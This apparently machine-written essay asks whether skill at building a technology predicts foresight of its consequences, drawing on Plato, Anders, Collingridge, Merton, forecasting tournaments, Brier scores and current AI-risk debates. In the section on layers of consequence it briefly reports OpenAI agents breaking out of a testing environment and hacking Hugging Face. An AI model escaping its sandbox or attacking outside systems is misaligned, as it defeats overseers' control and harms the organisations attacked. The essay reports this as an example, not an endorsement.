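# Does the intelligence needed to build a technology predict the ability to foresee its consequences? The evidence from AI and earlier technologies

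## The question and how it can be tested

Governments, investors and newspapers often ask the people who build a technology what it will do to the world. Philosophers have long asked whether those people deserve more trust than others on this subject, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question practical. The answer depends on whether people who are good at making a technology work do in fact tend to be good at foreseeing its consequences.

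The oldest well-known answer is no. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from about 370 BC, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invented arithmetic, geometry, astronomy, dice and writing. Theuth shows his inventions to Thamus, king of Egypt, and urges him to spread them among the people, promising that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that one man can invent an art but "only another can judge" how it will benefit or harm its users. He says that Theuth, as the father of writing, is so fond of it that he credits it with the opposite of its real effect. Thamus predicts that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories, and that they will read a great deal without instruction and seem wise when they are not.

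Thamus makes two complaints at once. One concerns ability: judging an art takes a different talent from inventing it. The other concerns motive, since a father is partial to his child. An inventor who suffered only from partiality might still foresee well once somebody corrected for it, while an inventor without the ability would not. Translators also differ on how much Thamus claims. In Benjamin Jowett's Victorian version of Plato, the inventor is merely "not always the best judge". A single inventor who judged well would refute the strong version, and a single inventor who judged badly is enough to prove the weak one, which nobody seriously doubts. What is worth knowing lies in between and is a matter of degree: how much, if at all, does skill at building raise the odds of foreseeing well? (The twentieth-century philosopher Günther Anders took a view close to the king's, that people can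 make more than they can imagine.)

Much of the argument over AI law now turns on the same point. In November 2026 the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, whom Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes, asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading AI companies needed to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Down To Earth's *We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans* has the premise in its plainest form: "when the companies themselves raise the alarm, we should listen". The Washington Post rejected that premise in an editorial, which The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* quotes. The people closest to AI, the Post wrote, have no "special knowledge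 of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become", and they cannot say how society will adapt. (The Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, co-founded an AI lab himself.)

Leading AI builders disagree about the technology's dangers. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both warn of catastrophe. So someone who defers to the best builders still has to decide which of them to believe.

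Thamus's complaint about motive is still made today. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that the AI company Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the dangers of AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander answers that AI experts with no company ties are just as worried, and that the company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies. If Alexander is right, that clears the builders of one motive, but the complaint about their ability remains, because sincere people can be wrong. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* accepts that many in the industry earnestly believe AI could do great harm, but calls their percentages guesswork.

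To test whether building skill predicts foresight, an investigator has to measure the two separately. *Building skill* is the knowledge and intelligence needed to make a technology work. *Foresight* is the ability to say in advance, with appropriate confidence, what a technology will lead to. Someone who states every forecast as a certainty but is right six times in ten therefore has less foresight than the hit rate suggests. A *builder* is someone who does the technical work, which excludes a chief executive who mainly raises money and many academics in the wider field. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) makes a similar distinction between experts, who can be identified from their résumés, and skilled forecasters, who have to demonstrate their skill where forecasts are scored. It treats the overlap between the two groups as an empirical question.

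### Four layers of consequence

"What the technology will lead to" is too broad for one test. A builder might foresee some consequences well and miss others entirely, so it helps to separate them into four layers.

*Capability* is what the technology can do. TheZvi's *AI #189* reported that in October 2026 OpenAI published AI solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, with an average of about three hours of computing per problem. Forecasting capability would have meant predicting when AI could do this.

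*Behaviour* is how the technology acts once it is running. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of their testing environment and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face. According to The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*, this alarmed the wider public. Someone could have correctly predicted that the agents would be able to hack a company without predicting that they would do it during a test.

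*Use* is what people do with the technology. By mid-2026 some people were using general-purpose AI models as automatic forecasters to bet on prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports one founder's claim that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months.

*Social effects* are consequences for the economy, politics and health, and the most debated example is the future of paid work. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the interviewer Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that many technologists look at rising capability charts and conclude that human labour will become unnecessary. Narayanan sees many bottlenecks between rising capability and that outcome, and expects the change to take decades. Even if he is wrong about the timescale, predicting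 social effects from capability requires a separate forecast, which can be wrong even when the capability forecast is right. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan wrote with Sayash Kapoor for AI Snake Oil, makes a related distinction between AI methods, applications and adoption, which each move on a different timescale.

An older case shows that people can forecast demand for a technology accurately without foreseeing what form it will take. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) retells a story about the planners at a large maker of mainframes, the room-sized computers that big organisations used. The planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but gave no serious thought to whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even if their figure had been exactly right, the company could not have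 learned from it whether customers would keep buying mainframes.

### Three comparisons

People who argue about the authority of builders tend to run together three questions:

- Do builders foresee better than the general public?
- Do builders foresee better than other able people, such as economists, historians or people with a proven record of forecasting?
- Do the best builders foresee better than ordinary builders?

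Each comparison matters to a different decision. A voter weighing an engineer's opinion against a neighbour's needs to know how engineers compare with the public. A government filling an advisory panel could appoint economists instead, so it needs to know whether engineers predict better than economists, not just better than the public. A reader deciding whether a Turing Award should add weight to a warning needs to know how the best builders compare with other builders.

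The answers can differ even in a tiny sample. Suppose nine people answer the same ten yes-or-no questions about what a technology will lead to (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Building skill, out of 10 | Forecasts right, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Three members of the public | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 5 |
| Three builders | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 8, 7 |
| Three able people who build nothing | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 9, 8 |

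On average, the builders answer two more questions correctly than the public and one fewer than the able non-builders. The most skilled builder does no better than the least skilled. In this sample, then, the builders' lead over the public is no reason to consult the most skilled builder rather than an able non-builder or a less skilled builder.

### The measuring tools

The usual summary of how closely two measures rise and fall together is the *correlation*, written *r*. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises, along a straight line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (they rise together exactly). To compute it, take each person's distance from the average on both measures, multiply the two distances, add up the products, and divide by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

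$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here *x* is building skill, *y* is the number of forecasts right, and the bars mark averages. For the public and the builders together, the invented numbers give a correlation of 0.87, which looks like strong support for trusting builders. With the able non-builders included it drops to 0.17. Among the builders alone it is exactly 0. All three figures are correct, and they answer different questions, so a reported correlation means little until the reader knows who was in the sample. (A real sample of builders would also suffer from range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when everyone already scores high on one measure.)

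The *standard deviation* is roughly the typical distance from the average. More exactly, it is the square root of the average squared distance. The six scores of the public and the builders average 6.3, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so the builders' lead of two questions is about 1.8 standard deviations. Researchers can use this unit to compare results from tests with different scales, and to interpret correlations. If building skill and foresight correlated at 0.3, the best straight-line guess would put a person one standard deviation above average in building skill 0.3 standard deviations above average in foresight.

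Counting right answers ignores confidence. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes it into account. It is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave (*p*) and what happened (*o*, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not):

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25 whatever happens. Forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes that each of ten events is 80% likely and eight of them happen, saying 80% each time gives an average of 0.16, while claiming certainty or hedging down to 60% gives 0.20. Some studies add the squared gap for the event *not* happening,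 which doubles every score. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) does this, so a 75% forecast that comes true scores 0.125 on its scale and 0.0625 on the scale above.

A single forecast is very little evidence of how good a forecaster is. In The Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner recall a prediction market that gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down the health-insurance law known as Obamacare. The court upheld the law, and a prominent journalist declared the forecast wrong, although the market had given that result a 25% chance. Only a long run of such forecasts could show whether events the market gives a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time. A fair comparison between forecasters also needs matching questions, because someone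 who forecasts the weather will usually earn better Brier scores than someone who forecasts rare disasters, even without being the better forecaster. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe the standard correction, which is to take a forecaster's score on each question, subtract the average score of everyone who answered it, and divide by the standard deviation.

Researchers most often compare experts with *superforecasters*, who are chosen by scores of this kind. In 2011 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, began a forecasting tournament on world affairs. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers online. After each season of about nine months and over 100 questions, it named the top 2% superforecasters, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters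 as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they did not fall back towards the average in either of the next two years, as would be expected if luck had put them at the top. One relevant limit of their record is that most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, as Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* notes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presented superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity as two groups with different claims to know the future. That is close to the comparison between builders and other able people, though an expert on a technology's risks may not have built any of it.

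### Forecasts that nobody can score

A Brier score requires a probability and an outcome that somebody can check by a certain date. Theuth offered neither when he promised that writing would make the Egyptians wiser, and Thamus's warning also lacked both. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, finds that modern pundits likewise leave out the conditions, the time frame or the likelihood. He thinks this is partly rational, because surprises keep happening and vagueness protects a pundit's standing with people who already agree.

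Even careful professionals can fail to notice that they read a vague forecast differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls an American intelligence estimate of March 1951 that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, took this to mean odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds each had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. No attack came, but nobody can now say whether the forecast was good or bad, because it scores 0.04 if read as 20% and 0.64 if read as 80%.

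A forecast can be as vague about the outcome as about its probability. Open Philanthropy quotes a forecast from 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the wording lets readers argue either way about whether that counts. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is specific enough to check, although, like most long-range forecasts of the time, it gave no degree of confidence.

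Warnings of human extinction are harder to test, even when they are precise. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That forecast has an outcome, a deadline and a lower bound on the probability. But if humanity survives the decade, a forecaster who said 10% would score 0.01 and one who said 1% would score 0.0001, a difference too small to settle anything from a single question. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to score them. Survival would not prove the reassuring builders right either, since a person who says 10% also expects survival. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that past cases can't provide the missing evidence. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents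 of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no comparable set of past events.

Tetlock is now part of a project that tries to get round this by also asking about smaller disasters. According to Harford, its questions range from losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People will be able to check the forecasts about the smaller disasters. Applying the results to the largest ones assumes that accuracy carries over, which the project cannot test in advance.

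## Reasons to expect the two abilities to go together or apart

When nobody can score a forecast, people rely on general reasons for trusting or distrusting the forecaster. For people who build a technology, these reasons conflict. One view is that they can also foresee its consequences, because they are clever and know things that others do not. Another is that building and foresight are separate abilities. Some critics argue that building a technology worsens a person's judgment of it, and some sceptics think consequences are too hard for anyone to foresee. These views predict different results for scored forecasts, so evidence can count against each of them.

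### Builders know more, and know it sooner

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and forecasters with high test scores tend to be more accurate. Building a difficult technology takes considerable ability, so builders as a group should forecast better than the public. But if this advantage came only from general ability, builders would also forecast elections better than the public, and they would forecast their own technology no better than equally able economists.

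Builders' knowledge is a better reason to prefer their forecasts about their own technology. Someone who understands how a device works can sometimes deduce its effects before anyone uses it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that most of the major successes involved harms that arose in familiar ways, even when the technology was new. The article notes that innovation doesn't change the chemical elements. A new kind of engine still burns fuel, so chemists can predict much of what will come out of the exhaust.

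The same article also gives a counterexample to this argument. Chemists understood chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, well enough to manufacture them in bulk. Nobody knew that chlorine from these gases destroys ozone high in the atmosphere until Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked it out in the 1970s. People can understand how a product works without knowing every process it will set off once it leaves the factory. AI builders often cannot even explain why a finished system acts as it does, because they train neural networks on data instead of writing out the rules.

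Builders also see results before anyone else. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do, how well their protective measures work and how large the risks are. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Outsiders forecasting the next model therefore had older evidence than insiders.

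Insiders' access to unpublished results is a good reason to listen to them, but it has less to do with skill at building than it seems. A manager who can see the test results has the same advantage as the engineer who ran them, and a brilliant engineer at another company does not have it. The advantage also shrinks for longer-range forecasts, since this month's unpublished results help a lot in predicting what the company will release next spring but very little in predicting the labour market in fifteen years.

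Builders may have a better sense of what they do not know, too. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), observe that engineers and weather forecasters typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. A structural engineer knows when to send a client to a chemical engineer. Kahneman and Klein connect this restraint with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Not all AI builders show it, since Hinton and Hubinger have both put numbers on human extinction. (They could reply that extinction by AI depends partly on how AI systems behave, which is their subject.)

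If this position is right, builders should forecast their own technology more accurately than the public and other able people do. Their lead should be largest on questions about capability and over short periods. Better builders should also forecast more accurately than ordinary builders who have seen the same results. If they do not, the accuracy that people credit to skill probably comes from private information.

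### People can make more than they can imagine

Günther Anders took the opposite view in *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), arguing that modern man's "capacity for action has outgrown his emotional, imaginative, and moral capacities". He called this mismatch the Promethean gap. In his account, a person can mourn one murder victim but not a million. People have scruples about killing one man, fewer about shooting a hundred, and none about bombing a city, because a city full of dead people "remains a mere word". Anders concluded that people commit the largest crimes more readily than small ones, since their inhibitions depend on being able to picture the result.

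In a 1957 essay reproduced on the website Aphelis, Anders wrote that those who control the bomb are as incompetent as everyone else, because human beings are "unable to conceive what we can construct". He later called modern people "inverted Utopians" because they cannot picture the world they make, which is the reverse of the ordinary utopian's problem. *Fear of AI is nothing new* applies the phrase to the public's failure to imagine what AI will do.

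It isn't obvious that Anders was talking about foresight at all. *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* lists several gaps that he had in mind, including those between doing and feeling and between knowledge and conscience. A military planner could estimate a bomb's death toll to within a few per cent and feel nothing. Anders would regard that planner as a perfect case of the gap, but the planner's Brier score would be excellent. And because Anders thought that everybody suffers from the gap, his argument gives no reason to trust the public, or King Thamus, more than the inventor. What it does suggest is that extra building skill will not help. (Anders hoped that people could stretch their imaginations by deliberate exercises, though he left open whether this would work.)

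Anders blamed the gap partly on the division of labour, in which each specialist understands only his own job and nobody sees the whole. This part of his argument is easier to test. If he was right, an engineer who oversees an entire system should foresee its effects better than an equally skilled engineer who works on one component.

Another reason to expect the two abilities to diverge is that a technology's use and social effects depend on people and institutions, which nobody learns about by making a machine work. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of fuel economy. When cars use less fuel per mile, driving gets cheaper and people drive more, which can undo up to a third of the saving. An engineer who designs an engine that burns 30% less fuel per mile might predict a 30% fall in fuel use, when the real fall could be as small as 20%. Even with perfect knowledge of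 the engine, the engineer would be wrong because of how drivers responded. According to the article, such effects will probably matter most for technologies with many possible uses, such as smartphones. It classes AI as an even harder case, a loose collection of capabilities under one name, whose risks depend on how people apply each of them.

Professional skill is often narrow. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for people who are expert at some of their tasks and not at others, and believe it is the rule in most professions. Auditors who are good with hard figures, such as the money customers owe, may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. If skill doesn't carry over even between two kinds of weather forecast, there is little reason to assume that people who are good at building neural networks are also good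 at predicting their effect on unemployment.

On this view, builders should be better than others at forecasting what a technology can do, somewhat better at forecasting how it will behave, and worse than economists or historians at forecasting its use and social effects. The last prediction is the weakest, because it assumes that economists and historians know enough about society to forecast it. Kahneman and Klein cite Tetlock's long study of political experts, who did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts. If institutions are unpredictable, knowing more about them than an engineer does may not improve forecasts much.

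A forecast can also depend on both technical and social questions. Whether AI will displace accountants depends on whether it can do their work reliably and on whether firms, clients and regulators will let it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a builder has an 80% chance of being right about the technical question and a 50% chance on the social one, while an economist has a 50% chance on the technical question and an 80% chance on the social one. If the chances are independent and a correct forecast requires both answers to be right, each of them forecasts correctly 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5). If each answers only the question they know better, their combined forecast is correct 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). A builder and an economist with equally poor records on AI and jobs may therefore know quite different things, which comparing only their scores would not show.

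### How building could distort judgment

Thamus suspected Theuth of favouring his own invention, and inventors today often also own shares in the companies developing theirs. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI with growing concerns about its direction and declined to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study of AI whistleblowing, he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing. Few people can ignore that much money when they decide what to say in public. It may not change what they believe, since an employee can privately expect disaster and keep quiet. If money affects only what people say, builders should give gloomier forecasts in anonymous surveys than under their own names.

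David Collingridge, a British scholar who studied how societies control technology, complained that scientific experts tend to be unduly optimistic and overly technical, and to serve the large organisations and governments that commission their work (Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). He also worried about fields that a few experts dominate. In the 1930s, the findings of one leading authority on lead in the environment, Kehoe, determined a safe exposure limit that turned out to be wrong.

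A forecaster's interests can bias a forecast only where the evidence is uncertain. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can take without ruining the stock, so political pressure pushes the official estimate towards the optimistic end of the range. An engineer with a stake in a product can't count a failed test as a pass, but if the evidence puts the chance of serious harm anywhere between 1% and 30%, the engineer can settle on 3% without noticing any dishonesty. Interests should therefore distort forecasts of social effects more than forecasts of capability.

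Pleasure in the work may matter as much as money. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, told a security hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. Oppenheimer was describing where scientists put their attention. People who have never thought about the consequences of their work might foresee them quite well if asked, and their inattention would be much easier to fix than a lack of ability.

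Self-selection can produce the same bias even if every individual judges honestly. Imagine ten equally skilled engineers who estimate the chance that their technology will do serious harm. The estimate best supported by all the evidence is 20%, and the engineers scatter around it:

| Estimate of serious harm | Engineers | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | Stay |
| 10% | 2 | Stay |
| 20% | 2 | Stay |
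| 30% | 2 | Leave for safety work |
| 35% | 2 | Leave for safety work |

The ten engineers' estimates average exactly 20%. But a later survey of the six who stayed would find an average of about 12%, and a survey of the four safety researchers would find 32.5%. Although nobody lied or was paid to believe anything, the builders look complacent and the safety researchers look alarmist, only because of how the engineers sorted themselves. The disagreement between the two groups also doesn't show where the right answer lies. In this example it falls between the two averages, but if the evidence had supported 35%, the same sorting would have produced the same averages.

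In practice, the sorting is less clear-cut. Some signers of the 2024 letter still worked at the companies they were warning about, and Hubinger works on safety inside an AI company. People sometimes join a lab because they are worried. Safety researchers also have an interest in the danger being seen as large, since that makes their work matter more.

The distortion argument as a whole can explain too much. If a builder is optimistic, critics can point to the share price, and if a builder is alarmed, they can say that alarm attracts investors. Because the argument fits both cases, it doesn't predict which view a builder will hold. It is worth testing only if critics specify the direction of the distortion in advance, for example that product teams will underestimate harm and safety teams will overestimate it.

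Even if builders were proven to be biased about risk, they could still be skilled at forecasting it. Suppose every builder halves the true probability of harm, calling a 20% risk 10% and a 60% risk 30%. These forecasts would score worse than unbiased ones, but they would still rank the risks correctly, and a reader who knew about the halving could double them to recover the true probabilities.

### Limits that apply to everyone

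In a 1936 article, the sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why actions have unexpected consequences. He did not assume that these consequences were bad. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, lists Merton's causes as ignorance, complexity, error, the pull of immediate interests, basic values and predictions made in public. Skill at building a technology affects these causes differently.

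Ignorance is the simplest reason people fail to foresee consequences. People act without all the relevant knowledge, which is often sensible because learning more takes time they could spend on something else. Builders know more than others about their own device, so skill at building helps reduce this ignorance.

Complexity, which Merton discussed together with ignorance, is different because an engineer has no special way around it. Sometimes so many circumstances interact that a tiny change in one of them alters the whole result. Kahneman and Klein point out that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody can say how.

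Merton argues that error comes mostly from the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. Experience can make this worse. A builder whose last three products did no harm has some reason to expect the same of the fourth, and may not notice that the fourth is a different kind of product.

The pull of immediate interests affects people who want the intended result so much that they do not consider any others. Oppenheimer's scientists are an example. People who feel bound by basic values to act also do not stop to work out the results. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, in which hard work and thrift produced wealth that then undermined the austere life behind it. A programmer who believes that all software should be free might likewise publish a dangerous tool without asking who will use it.

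Finally, a public prediction can change the outcome. Merton's example was Marx's forecast that workers would grow steadily poorer, which helped inspire the labour movement that slowed the process. An AI builder who warns of a disaster may persuade a government to prevent it, and will then look like a bad forecaster. This happens most to people whom others believe, so respected builders may end up with worse records than obscure ones who said the same thing.

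Skill at building a technology, then, clearly reduces only one of Merton's six causes, ignorance. It leaves complexity and basic values roughly unchanged, and may worsen error, the pull of immediate interests and the effect of public predictions.

Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young and easy to change, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the harm is plain, other things depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the car's design and use, but they could not foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. People now know about the pollution, but whole cities depend on cars.

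Croy objects that ignorance comes in degrees. He questions whether the electric car of 1990 was new in the way that the car of 1908 was. People in 1990 could not predict everything that would follow from adopting electric cars, but they could predict far more than people in 1908 could about cars. Croy also points out a problem with the remedy proposed by Collingridge, who was sceptical about foresight and preferred technologies whose mistakes are cheap to discover and correct. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires some foresight about how bad the mistakes will be.

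Collingridge's wording also leaves room for some foresight, because he says only that people cannot know *enough to justify control*. Someone who had given leaded petrol a 30% chance of causing widespread harm, when everyone else said 1%, would have shown foresight without persuading any government to ban it.

Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma, but it fits his argument awkwardly. Many people in the 1970s expected catastrophe. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts the actual harm. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the 1986 disaster, and the article cites a projection of about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal power killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010.

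This record supports the sceptics in one way, since the people who forecast catastrophe were wrong. It also shows that engineers could control a danger without foreseeing exactly how it would arise, by building in several layers of protection. Fear probably helped too. According to the article, strict safety rules met little political opposition because everyone dreaded an accident. The forecasts of catastrophe may therefore have helped to prevent one, as Merton would have expected.

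Superforecasters keep their lead over other people from year to year on questions a few months ahead, so it is false that nobody can foresee much in general. That view could still hold for the distant future and for social effects, where far fewer forecasts have been scored. If it does, builders, economists and the public should all score about equally badly there, and none of them should do much better than a simple rule such as "next year will be like this year".

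### What builders get to practise

Kahneman and Klein's article offers a way to predict where each of these arguments should hold. Kahneman had spent his career showing how often intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitions were remarkably good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition depends on recognising patterns, and that people can learn it only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that some signs reliably go with some outcomes, and people must have the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

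Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, because sick babies show early signs and the nurses soon learn whether they were right. People who pick stocks do not meet the first condition, since any public sign that a share will rise is already in its price. People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they meet the conditions. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in making decisions exists, but only under conditions that researchers can specify.

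A software engineer who changes a program and expects it to pass a test can run the test and learn within minutes, from a clear pass or fail, whether the expectation was right. If the test fails, the engineer can look for the reason, change one thing and try again. Programs also behave much the same from one day to the next. Both conditions therefore hold, and after some years the engineer's hunches about programs deserve a good deal of trust.

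Suppose the same engineer also expects the program to reduce employment in some trade. The answer takes perhaps ten years to arrive. When it does, it is ambiguous, because a recession or a change in the law may have moved employment too. The engineer can't rerun the decade without the program, and the next technology will arrive in a different economy. The table shows how quickly the opportunities to learn run out, using rough waiting times and assuming that the engineer makes one forecast at a time:

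| Layer | Example of a forecast | Wait for the answer | Answers in a 40-year career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The next version will pass this test | One working day | About 10,000 |
| Behaviour | The system will refuse dangerous requests from users | One month | 480 |
| Use | Most customers will use it for their jobs | Two years | 20 |
| Social effects | It will reduce employment in this trade | Ten years | 4 |

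A forecaster learns very little from the outcomes of four forecasts. Someone who is right only 60% of the time has a 48% chance of getting at least three of the four right, and could easily end a career with a reputation for foresight. Making many forecasts at once helps less than it seems, because forecasts about the same decade tend to be right or wrong together.

The daily feedback may even do harm. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments but little on their long-term ones, and who carry their confidence in the first over to the second. An engineer who is proved right about programs every day could easily come to trust their own judgment on other subjects too. If so, as questions move from capability towards social effects, builders' accuracy should fall while their confidence stays high, which should worsen their Brier scores.

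Quick feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. Genus and Stirling describe something similar in Collingridge's work on energy planning. Planners forecast that demand for electricity would grow and built enough power stations to meet it. Consumers responded to the plentiful supply by using more, and the forecast came true. The planners had good reason to think they understood demand, but they had partly created it. Builders who also decide how to release and sell their technology can make the same mistake when they forecast how people will use it.

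Other experts also get little feedback on such forecasts, so the lack of it is no reason to prefer them to engineers. An economist who forecasts the effect of AI on jobs waits as long as an engineer to find out whether the forecast was right, and gets just as few results. Tournament forecasters have one advantage, because they receive scores on hundreds of questions and can learn how confident their evidence should make them. But those questions resolve within months, so the practice may not carry over to a technology's distant effects any better than an engineer's does.

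Kahneman and Klein were also writing about intuition, but builders can forecast in other ways. They can look up how long earlier technologies took to spread, or try a product on a thousand users before releasing it to everyone. Kahneman and Klein note that when the available evidence is only weakly predictive, simple statistical formulas often beat human judges, largely because a formula treats the same evidence the same way every time. A builder who uses such methods might forecast social effects better than an economist who relies on a hunch. But the advantage would come from the methods, which an economist could use just as well.

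## Measured links between intelligence and forecasting accuracy

Psychologists have given intelligence tests to several large groups of people and then scored their forecasts. The results test the simplest argument for trusting builders' foresight, which is that builders are intelligent and intelligent people forecast better. They provide less evidence on whether builders' knowledge of a technology helps them foresee its consequences, because nearly all the questions were about elections, wars and prices, and hardly anyone was making forecasts about a technology they had built.

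### Test scores in the forecasting tournaments

Mellers and colleagues studied 743 people who took part in both of the Good Judgment Project's first two years and made at least 30 predictions. Everyone had a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Before each season they took a set of tests. One used Raven's matrices, puzzles in which a person picks the missing piece of a pattern of shapes. Another measured reflection, the habit of checking an answer that seems obvious. For instance, participants had to judge whether "all flowers have petals" and "roses have petals" together prove that roses are flowers. They don't, even though the conclusion is true. A third tested numeracy. The participants then forecast up to 199 events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by April 2012, and could revise each forecast until the question closed.

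The intelligence tests together had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy, so variation in test scores was associated with about 5% (0.22 squared) of the variation in accuracy.

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, repeated the exercise with two groups in a later IARPA tournament. The 2018 forecasters were unpaid volunteers, and the 2019 forecasters were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for money. The table gives the correlations from all three groups, with signs arranged so that a positive number always means better forecasts.

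| Measure | Good Judgment Project, 2011–13 (743 people) | Volunteers, 2018 (326 people) | Paid workers, 2019 (547 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern puzzles | 0.23 | 0.15 | not tested |
| Reflection | 0.15 | 0.20 | not tested |
| Numeracy | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Completing number series | not tested | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Political knowledge | 0.18 to 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
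| Accuracy on earlier questions | not given in this form | 0.36 | 0.54 |

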